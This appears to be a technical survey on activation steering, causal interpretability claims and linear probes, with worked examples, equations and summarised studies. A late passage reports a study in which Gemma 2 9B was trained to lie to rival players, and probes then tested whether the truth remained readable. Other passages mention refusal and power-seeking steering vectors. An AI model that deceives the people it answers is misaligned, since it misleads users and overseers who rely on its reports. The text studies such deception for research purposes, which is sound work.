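$$\frac{\alpha\,(v \odot g)W_K}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_j + \alpha v)}$$

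to the key at position $j$, and the denominator varies between positions. At a position with state $(3, 4)$ the factor multiplying $v$ is 0.53, and at one with state $(30, 40)$ it is 0.06. The steered keys therefore differ by more than a constant, and attention can shift towards or away from positions with short hidden states.

Rotary position encoding, which Llama-style models use, also prevents the cancellation. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. The key computed from $v$ starts out the same at every position, but the rotation makes it vary. Its contribution to the score therefore depends on $i - j$, which can favour nearer or more distant tokens regardless of their content.

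The effect on attention also depends on which positions the researcher steers. If the researcher steers only the response, the key of $v$ raises or lowers the scores of response tokens but not those of prompt tokens. The extra terms no longer cancel, so attention can shift between the prompt as a whole and the response as a whole.

When $\alpha$ is very large and every position is steered, normalisation makes all the hidden states nearly equal to $\mathrm{norm}(v)$, so the keys become nearly identical too. Apart from the effect of rotary encoding, the head then spreads its attention evenly over the text.

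### What attention heads write

The value side is simpler. Still without normalisation, the output of a head with $v$ at every position is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(h_j + \alpha v)W_V W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O + \alpha\, v W_V W_O$$

because the attention weights sum to one. Sinii and colleagues give this derivation. The head adds $\alpha v W_V W_O$ to the stream wherever it reads from, so changing the attention pattern changes only how it mixes the original content.

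Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on two positions. If both positions carry the vector, it adds $(0.3 + 0.7)\,\alpha v W_V W_O$ to the head's output, and swapping the weights changes nothing. If only the first position carries it, it adds $0.3\,\alpha v W_V W_O$, and swapping the weights more than doubles that amount. The effect of adding the vector at a single position therefore depends on how much later tokens attend to that position, unlike the effect of adding it at every position.

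Cheng and colleagues extended the result to models with RMSNorm. They define a head's steering value vector as

$$\mathrm{svv}(v) = (v \odot g)\,W_V W_O$$

and show that the head's output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\frac{h_j \odot g}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_j + \alpha v)}\,W_V W_O \;+\; c_i\,\mathrm{svv}(v), \qquad c_i = \alpha \sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_j + \alpha v)}$$

At layers further from the injection, $h_j$ stands for everything in the stream except $\alpha v$, including any changes $\alpha v$ caused in the outputs of earlier layers. The steering value vector depends only on $v$ and the weights, so one can compute it without a prompt. The prompt affects only the coefficient $c_i$, which always has the same sign as $\alpha$.

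Normalisation brings back some dependence on the attention pattern. For example, if the states $(3, 4)$ and $(30, 40)$ are both steered with $\alpha = 2$, $c_i$ is about 0.20 with attention weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and about 0.38 with the weights swapped. The head adds the same direction in both cases.

An attention head can turn a steering vector that is unreadable under the logit lens into a readable one. Cheng and colleagues trained a refusal vector for Gemma 2 2B whose top tokens included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". The steering value vector of one head in layer 16 instead had top tokens such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". They picked these examples from the top 20 tokens in each list, so the full lists are less tidy. The top tokens for another head, in layer 17, made sense only after flipping the vector's sign, so that head apparently counteracted the refusal that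 the others promoted.

The formula covers only the direct effect of $v$ on a head. $v$ may also change the output of an earlier block, and that change then reaches the head as part of $h_j$.

### Feed-forward blocks

So far, $v$ has either kept its direction or been mapped to another fixed direction by a head's weights. The neurons in a feed-forward block are nonlinear, so adding $v$ can also activate a neuron that was inactive. For example, a neuron might take the dot product of the normalised state with $(1, -1)$ and apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without steering, the dot product is $0.85 - 1.13 = -0.28$, so the neuron outputs 0. With $\alpha = 2$, the dot product is $1.31 - 0.53 \approx 0.79$ (computed before rounding), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron then adds to the stream its own output vector, which may point in a direction unrelated to $v$.

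Steering has no effect on the neuron until $\alpha = 0.5$, where the steered state is $(3.5, 3.5)$ and the neuron starts to respond. At much larger $\alpha$, normalisation limits the response, which reaches 1.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and cannot exceed 2.

In the gated blocks of Llama-style models, let $a = uW_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $b = uW_{\mathrm{up}}$, so that $\sigma(a)$ holds the neurons' gates and $b$ their content. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out what a small change $\Delta u$ in the input does to such a block:

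$$\Delta\mathrm{MLP} \approx \left[\sigma'(a) \odot b \odot (\Delta u\, W_{\mathrm{gate}}) + \sigma(a) \odot (\Delta u\, W_{\mathrm{up}})\right]W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

The $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ term describes how steering opens or closes gates on existing content, and the $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ term describes how it changes the content behind gates that are already open. The error grows with the square of $\Delta u$.

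When the added vector is larger, the interaction between gate and content can be the largest part of the change in their product. If steering raises the gate from 0.1 to 0.5 and the content from 1 to 3, the product rises from 0.1 to 1.5. The gate change alone adds 0.4 and the content change alone adds 0.2. The other 0.8 comes from both changing together, which the first-order formula leaves out.

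Adila and colleagues derived the formula to compare steering with fine-tuning. Small changes to $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ have effects of the same form as a change to the block's input. A change to $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ adds another term, so they recommend steering after the block, where the added vector can account for it.

### The first-order approximation

For a small enough $\alpha$, one can replace all of these steps with a single matrix. Let $z(h)$ be the logits as a function of the hidden state at the injection layer. Then

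$$z(h + \alpha v) \approx z(h) + \alpha\, vJ$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every coordinate of $h$. For a vector added after layer 16 it has the form

$$J = (I + J_{17})(I + J_{18})\cdots(I + J_{32})\,J_{\mathrm{out}}$$

$J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$'s update, $J_{\mathrm{out}}$ covers the last normalisation and the unembedding, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection. Multiplying out the sixteen brackets gives 65,536 terms, one for each set of layers that could process the change. The term that takes $I$ from every bracket is the direct path to the logits. Because attention mixes positions, the full Jacobian also includes a block for each pair of positions. Some directions $v$ have no first-order effect because $vJ$ is zero, which matters for interpreting what a steering vector represents.

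In the example, RMSNorm's own Jacobian removes the part of $v$ that lies along $h$ and divides the rest by $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$, which gives a change of about $(0.32, -0.24)$ per unit of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the predicted state is $(1.17, 0.89)$ and the true one is $(1.13, 0.85)$. Halving $\alpha$ cuts the length of the error from 0.057 to 0.014, about a quarter, as one would expect if the error grows with $\alpha^2$. In general, Taylor's theorem limits the error to

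$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\max_{t}\left\lVert \frac{d^2}{dt^2}\, z(h + tv) \right\rVert$$

with $t$ between 0 and $\alpha$. The approximation is therefore good when the push is small or the network curves little along $v$.

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) uses a bound of the same kind, but its strengths scale changes to the model's weights rather than a vector in the stream. The method converts fine-tuned weights into steering vectors by taking the derivative of the hidden state with respect to those strengths. This derivative varies by input, so the method averages it over many examples, which introduces a second source of error. In ordinary steering, $J$ similarly depends on the prompt's hidden states, so the same $v$ can raise a logit in one context and lower it in another.

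At larger strengths, the approximation overestimates the effect where normalisation saturates and underestimates it where steering switches on an inactive neuron. At $\alpha = 10$, it predicts a normalised state of $(4.02, -1.24)$, about three times as long as any normalised state can be. The ReLU neuron above has a slope of zero at the unsteered state, so the Jacobian predicts no response at any strength, but the neuron's true output at $\alpha = 2$ is 0.79. The smooth activation functions in current models usually have a small slope there instead of zero, but the prediction is still too low.

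One remedy is to take the Jacobian at several strengths along the way. The exact change is the integral

$$z(h + \alpha v) - z(h) = \int_0^{\alpha} v\,J(h + tv)\,dt$$

and Cheng and colleagues approximate a similar average with ten evenly spaced strengths when they estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to steering. Updating the Jacobian does not always help, however. *FishBack* (2026) steers in 30 small steps and estimates the Jacobian by random sampling. Recomputing it at each step cost about 30 times as much and gave less accurate results than keeping the first estimate, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the drift. Neither approach extends across a whole response. Once the steered model chooses a different token, its later hidden states come from a different text, and no derivative taken on the original text describes them.

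## Four causal claims that a steering experiment may be asked to support

Suppose a researcher subtracts a model's mean layer-16 hidden state on casual messages from its mean on formal letters, and scales the result to length 1 to get a "formality" vector $v$. When the researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden states, a reply that began "Hi! Friday works" now begins "Dear Ms Hall, I would be pleased to meet on Friday". The researcher might draw any of four conclusions from this, each needing stronger evidence than the last.

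The effect claim is that adding $v$ changes a specified behaviour. A full statement includes the prompts, layer, positions, strength and measure. For example, adding $8v$ at every position after layer 16 might raise the average formality of replies to 200 emails from 2 to 8 out of 10.

The pathway claim is that specific downstream components, such as one attention head in layer 20, carry this change. This claim can be false even if the effect claim is true, because $v$ may raise the logits of "Dear" and "sincerely" directly through the skip connection. In that case, the replies would stay just as formal if the researcher held the head's output at its unsteered value.

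The natural-use claim is that the hidden state's component along $v$, $c = h \cdot v$, helps cause the formality of the model's replies when it isn't being steered. This can be false even if steering works entirely through the head. In ordinary text, $c$ might stay between −1 and 1, where the head doesn't respond to it, and something else would determine the formality of the replies. Steering would still work if it pushed $c$ to around 8, where the head does respond.

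The representation claim is that $v$ is how the model encodes formality itself. Suppose $c$ is high whenever the reader is a stranger, and this makes the model write more formally. The natural-use claim is then true. But if a user asks for a mock-solemn letter to an old friend, the reply is formal even though $c$ is low. The representation claim is false in this model, because $v$ encodes whether the reader is a stranger, and formality is only one consequence.

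The four claims don't form a strict order in which each implies the ones before it. For example, $c$ may help cause formality in ordinary text even if the researcher has named the wrong head, or if adding more of $v$ has no further effect.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure measures loose wording more than false findings.

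### Setting a variable and observing it

Across many unsteered prompts, a high $c$ may correlate with formal replies. This alone doesn't show that $c$ causes them, because the prompt affects both. For example, a letter to a judge may raise $c$ and also make the reply formal through directions unrelated to $v$.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to separate the two cases. $P(Y \mid C = 3)$ is the distribution of the output among runs where $c$ happens to be 3, while $P(Y \mid do(C = 3))$ is its distribution when somebody sets $c$ to 3. In a causal graph, setting a variable deletes every arrow that points into it and leaves the rest of the system alone, which *Causality, mediation and time* describes as surgery on the graph. The graph for the formality experiment is:

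```
prompt X ---> hidden states H ---> head M ---> output Y
                     |                            ^
                     +----- all other paths ------+
```

Here $H$ stands for the hidden states at all positions after layer 16.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, distinguish a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a constant, from a soft one, which replaces the rule that computes it. Steering is soft because it replaces $H = f(X)$ with $H = f(X) + \alpha v$. This keeps the arrow from $X$ to $H$, so a steered letter to a judge still differs from a steered note to a friend. To write steering with the ordinary do-operator, one can treat its strength as a variable $A$ with an arrow into $H$ and compare $do(A = \alpha)$ with $do(A = 0)$.

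This comparison establishes the effect claim. The experimenter chooses $A$, so nothing in the prompt or the model can influence both $A$ and the output. If the two runs use the same prompts, weights and decoding rule, only the vector can explain a difference between them. This holds even though the experimenter computed $v$ from correlations. If the formal letters were also longer, $v$ may partly encode length, and "formality vector" may be a bad name for it. Its measured effect on the formality score is still real for the prompts and strengths in the experiment.

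The natural-use claim needs more evidence because the experiment compares $c$ with $c + \alpha$, and an unsteered model may never produce a value as high as $c + \alpha$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the ReLU neuron output zero until $\alpha$ passed 0.5. If ordinary inputs never move the state that far, this neuron can transmit a steering effect without playing any part in the model's normal operation. Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the steered activations have the same value for every possible input. Steering them can still change the output, but they cannot explain why the model behaves differently on different inputs.

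### Total, direct and indirect effects

The pathway claim requires dividing the effect of steering between routes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, gives definitions that also work for nonlinear systems. Let $Y(a, m)$ be the average formality score when the steering strength is $a$ and the head's output is $m$, and let $M_a$ be the output the head produces at strength $a$. Then

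$$\text{total effect} = Y(\alpha, M_\alpha) - Y(0, M_0)$$
$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(\alpha, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)$$
$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(0, M_\alpha) - Y(0, M_0)$$

To measure the direct effect, the researcher steers the model but holds the head at its unsteered output. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves the model unsteered and inserts the output that the head produced under steering. Suppose the four kinds of run give these scores:

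| Steering vector | Head's output | Formality score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Unsteered | 2 |
| Present | Steered | 8 |
| Present | Unsteered | 3 |
| Absent | Steered | 4 |

The total effect is 6, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 3, not 6, because the head's output has a larger effect when the rest of the stream also carries $v$. Freezing the head removes 5 of the 6 points, while inserting only its steered output produces 2, so a researcher who ran just one of these tests could report that the head carries either 83% or 33% of the effect.

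Pearl proved that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from steered to unsteered. Here that is $1 - (3 - 8) = 6$.

The result also depends on the value at which the researcher holds the head. In Pearl's example, a drug works only alongside aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because this effect is defined with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. If a doctor fixes the aspirin at one tablet, the drug does have an effect, which Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. Setting a head's output to zero, as some ablation studies do, likewise measures a controlled direct effect, and the result can differ from that of holding the head at its unsteered output.

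Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A language model, however, can process the same text with and without steering, as long as the researcher fixes the text in advance.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Adding $v$ tests sufficiency, meaning whether more of $v$ is enough to produce formal replies. The natural-use claim also needs a test of necessity, meaning whether replies become less formal when the researcher removes the model's own component along $v$. One way is to replace each hidden state by

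$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + \bar{c}\,v$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $h \cdot v$ over some reference prompts. If a letter to a judge has $c = 3$ and the reference average is 0.5, the edit lowers $c$ to 0.5 and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. Suppose the formality of the reply then falls from 9 to 6. The component was contributing, though other directions evidently contribute too. Setting $c$ to zero instead could mislead, because zero may be an unusual value. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, pass on this warning for ablation in general, since later parts of the network may rely on a component's typical output as a constant.

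Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. Adding $v$ may make replies formal through a route that the unsteered model doesn't use, in which case removing the activations' component along $v$ won't make its replies less formal. Conversely, the model may need a direction that carries basic grammar to write a formal letter, but adding more of that direction won't make a casual message formal. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may still normally use it, because later layers may compensate for the removal.

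Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual question about what a particular output would have been without the component. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a network whose weights are known, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with $c$ replaced and see what the output would have been. Interpreting the edit is harder, because the rerun cannot show that lowering $c$ removed only formality.

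### Interchange interventions

Instead of choosing a value for $c$, a researcher can take it from another real run. In an interchange intervention, the model processes a source input and a base input, and the researcher replaces part of the base run's internal state with the corresponding part from the source run. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a formal definition and credits the method to earlier work by Geiger and colleagues. "Activation patching" usually means the same operation. To swap only the component along $v$, one computes

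$$h'_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} + \left[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot v\right] v$$

For example, let the base be a message asking a friend to move lunch, with $c = -1$, and let the source be a letter to a landlord, with $c = 3$. The edit gives the lunch message a $c$ of 3. If the reply becomes formal, an ordinary difference in $c$ is enough to change the tone in this context. The reverse swap gives the landlord letter a $c$ of −1 and tests whether its formality depends on the higher value. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both directions, following advice from Heimersheim and Nanda. The model itself produced both values of $c$, although a swapped value may still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the base state.

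Interchange interventions can also test the representation claim, if the researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the behaviour. Suppose the model has one variable for formality, which depends on the audience and the user's instructions and controls the greeting, the contractions and the sign-off. The model then predicts that swapping $c$ will change all three to match the source and leave the topic unchanged. It also predicts that using the mock-solemn letter to a friend as the source will make the lunch message formal. If $v$ only encodes whether the reader is a stranger, that swap will not make the message formal.

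Geiger and colleagues point out that a successful analysis of this kind implies an ability to control the model, but not the reverse. Joshi and colleagues similarly call a working steering vector a "control handle". Before treating it as the model's own variable for a concept, they want evidence that it transfers to new kinds of text, affects that concept specifically, and combines properly with the model's other computations.

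### Amnesic probing

A natural-use test can remove every direction a linear classifier could use to detect a property, instead of just one. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from the hidden states, projected out the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

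Any large edit might harm prediction, so they ran two controls. In one they removed the same number of random directions. In the other they gave the property back as an explicit label and retrained the final layer, to check that the loss of that property explained the damage. These are the results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict, where its unedited accuracy was about 94%:

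| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
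| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal hurt word prediction. Even with the target word masked, removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it to 55%.

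The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states destroys almost everything, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties at the top of the table. In their repeat with the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties.

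A gentler method removes one difference-in-means direction per class, like the usual steering vector. Removing 41 such directions for dependency labels lowered word accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random ones left it at 94%. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy fell to 65%, and the random control again did almost no damage. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave smaller drops, to 87% and 71%. BERT therefore does seem to use dependency information, but most of the original 87-point drop came from damage to other information.

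Removal can also be incomplete. Elazar and colleagues found that after they removed a property at one layer, probes at later layers could often detect it again. According to Davies and Khakzar, stronger removal methods leave less of the property behind but risk damaging more of everything else. A null result applies only to the layer tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries before the last layer. They urge caution in reading their results causally, because a probe may rely on features that merely correlate with the property.

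### Can the front-door criterion identify the effect of steering?

In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) argue that the front-door criterion from causal inference identifies the effect of steering from ordinary forward passes, without intervening on the model.

The front-door criterion applies when a hidden factor may influence both a treatment and its outcome. A standard example is a gene that might promote both smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate its effect from data on smoking, tar and cancer, without measuring the gene. According to *An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024), the mediator (here, tar) must intercept every causal path from treatment to outcome, nothing may confound the treatment with the mediator, and the treatment must block every back-door path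 (a non-causal connection through a shared cause) from the mediator to the outcome. Every relevant combination of treatment and mediator must also have a probability above zero, a condition known as positivity.

Doan and colleagues use the graph $X \to H \to Y$, from prompt to hidden state to output. They assume that no unmeasured factor confounds $H$ and $Y$, that $X$ accounts for all back-door paths between them, and that $P(H = h \mid X) > 0$ for all relevant states. For a steering vector $\delta$, they derive

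$$P(Y \mid do(H = h + \delta)) = \sum_{h'} P(Y \mid H = h + \delta, X = x)\,P(H = h' \mid X = x)$$

Transformers meet the assumptions about confounding because the weights are frozen and the hidden states depend only on the text, which the researcher can see. The assumption that $H$ intercepts every path holds for the next token if $H$ includes the states at every position. Doan and colleagues instead define $H$ as the hidden state at one position and call this the complete state of the stream. But later layers also read keys and values from other positions, so the prompt can affect the output without passing through that state.

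Positivity fails because a frozen transformer computes exactly one hidden state for a given text. That state has probability 1, and every other state, including the steered state $h + \delta$, has probability 0, so ordinary data cannot show what follows the steered state. This violation results from determinism, yet Doan and colleagues defend positivity by noting that the early layers are a deterministic, smooth function into a continuous space.

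The formula also targets the wrong effect. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes the criterion as identifying the effect of the treatment, which here would be the prompt, whereas steering intervenes on the mediator. In the sum above, the first factor does not contain $h'$ and the second factor sums to 1, so the right-hand side reduces to $P(Y \mid H = h + \delta, X = x)$. This is the output distribution in unsteered runs that reach the steered state, but there are no such runs.

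None of this undermines the paper's steering results. Doan and colleagues test the effect directly by adding $\delta$ and running the remaining layers, so they don't need a front-door argument. Their vectors, which change only some of the 4,096 coordinates, scored about 2.87 on a four-point scale for power-seeking, compared with 2.94 for a vector that could change all of them. This supports an effect claim for their vectors.

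The paper goes further and concludes that the chosen coordinates mediate the behaviour. Its main evidence is that, after steering at layer 15, 27% of coordinates accounted for 94% of the change in activations at layer 16. But the skip connection carries the added vector straight to layer 16, so the coordinates that received it should change most whether or not they affect power-seeking. The paper also writes the total effect as the sum of an indirect effect through the mediating coordinates and a direct effect through the rest, a decomposition that in general requires linearity.

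### The minimum test for each claim

For the formality vector, these are the least demanding experiments that could support each claim:

| Claim | Minimum test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: adding $v$ makes replies more formal | Run the same prompts with and without $\alpha v$, keeping everything else fixed | The average formality score rises |
| Pathway: a named head carries the change | Steer with the head held at its unsteered output, then insert its steered output into an unsteered run | Holding the head removes much of the effect, and inserting its output reproduces much of it |
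| Natural use: the model's own component along $v$ helps cause formality | Without steering, replace $h \cdot v$ with a reference value or one from another real prompt, and make equally large edits along random directions | Formality changes in the predicted direction, and by more than with random directions |
| Representation: $v$ encodes formality | Swap $h \cdot v$ between prompts where formality varies independently of audience, topic and length, including new kinds of text | Greeting, contractions and sign-off follow the source's formality, while unrelated content stays the same |

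## Probes and other readouts compared with interventions

Every test in that table changes the model's hidden states. Much of the published evidence about what hidden states contain comes instead from readouts, which leave the states unchanged. The most common readout is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as formality, from a hidden state.

### Training and scoring a probe

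A researcher runs the model on texts labelled formal ($y = 1$) or informal ($y = 0$) and saves the hidden state $h$ at one layer, often at the last token. The probe has a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, and gives the probability

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps $w$ short. The language model's weights stay frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method under this name as a way to compare layers, and found that classes were easier to separate in deeper layers.

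Researchers test the probe on texts not used to train it, and measure its accuracy or the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a random formal text has a higher $w \cdot h$ than a random informal one. If two formal texts score 3 and 1 and two informal texts score 2 and 0, the formal text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

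A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the usual ones, such as always guessing the most common label or training the same probe on a network with random weights. Probes on random networks do surprisingly well because even random features preserve a lot of information about the input.

### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task by itself, relying little on the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy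 on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random labels, which reduced its selectivity to 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that the word is easier to recognise from that layer.

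*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed label makes the task unnatural, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to extend the idea to properties of whole sentences, such as formality. Recent work adapts the control to the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. Compared with control probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, the real probes had an AUROC that was higher by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5 7B.

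### What a high score leaves open

Even a selective probe may read information that the model never uses. The skip connection can carry that information past later blocks that don't use it, and a probe can still pick it up there. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. Amnesic probing found a similar gap in BERT between how well probes could read phrase boundaries and how much the model used them.

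It can also be unclear which property a probe has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. On rival trials, the ally-trained probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006, an almost perfect inversion. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still readable, even though the first probe's score could look like evidence that the model had hidden or erased it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating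 the two labels.

### Why the best detector can be a poor steering vector

A probe's direction and a difference-in-means vector answer different needs. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean hidden state of formal texts minus that of informal texts, and let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance, which describes how hidden states vary among texts with the same label. With vectors written as columns, the average scores of the two classes differ by $w^\top \Delta\mu$, and scores within a class have variance $w^\top \Sigma_W w$. The best linear detector makes the gap large relative to the spread, so it maximises

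$$\frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W w}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$\Sigma_W w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_W w}{w^\top \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu$$

The fraction is just a number, and rescaling $w$ does not change how it ranks texts, so

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression with enough data finds the same direction.

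For example, suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state averages 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, while the second averages 0 for both. Both coordinates also rise and fall with the length of the text, which adds a shared variation with variance 4, and the second has further noise of its own with variance 1. Then

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

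The second coordinate alone contains no information about formality, but the best detector gives it a large negative weight because subtracting it cancels most of the variation due to length. If the distributions are normal, this detector has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the mean difference.

Scaled to length 1 for use as a steering vector, the same direction is $(0.78, -0.62)$. If later layers set the tone from the first coordinate alone, adding this vector has 78% of the effect of adding the mean difference, $(1, 0)$. It also lowers the second coordinate, which might make the reply shorter. But if later layers compute $5h_1 - 4h_2$, a step of length 1 along the discriminant raises the result by 6.4, compared with 5 for the mean difference. The effect of steering depends on later layers, while the formula for the best detector uses only the distribution of hidden states.

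*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the distinction using terms that Haufe and colleagues introduced in neuroimaging. A probe is a "filter", the direction from which one can best read the concept, and the mean difference is a "pattern", the direction in which hidden states move when the concept changes. Multiplying the discriminant, which is a filter, by the covariance of all the hidden states recovers the pattern. In the example, with equally many formal and informal texts, the covariance has rows $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 5)$. Multiplying it by the discriminant $(5, -4)$ gives $(9, 0)$, which points along $\Delta\mu$.

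### Probing and steering along one family of directions

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the best detector and the best steering vector are in real models. They used a family of directions that runs between the two candidates:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ keeps the full correction for within-class variation, while a very large $\lambda$ removes it and leaves only the difference between the class means. They expressed $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the two-dimensional example, $\tau$ is 4.5, and setting $\lambda = \tau$ gives the direction $(0.92, -0.39)$, which lies between the fully corrected direction and the mean difference.

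They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared all directions at the same side effect, so that none could do better just by disturbing the model more. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering, on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The allowed divergence was small, at 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats.

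In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best near $\lambda = \tau$. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 there and 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times $\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay nearer the mean difference than the best probing directions did, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where adding the mean difference shifted the model's preference slightly toward false answers.

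Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$, matters. Directions at the probe end had a cosine similarity of 0.25–0.46 with $\Delta\mu$, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3–1.5 times as large, which was not enough to make up the loss. A calculation based on this assumption predicted the shape of the steering curves well, with correlations of at least 0.91, but not always their height. For truthfulness at $\lambda = \tau$ in Gemma, it predicted an effect 33% as large as the mean difference's, but the measured effect was 64% as large.

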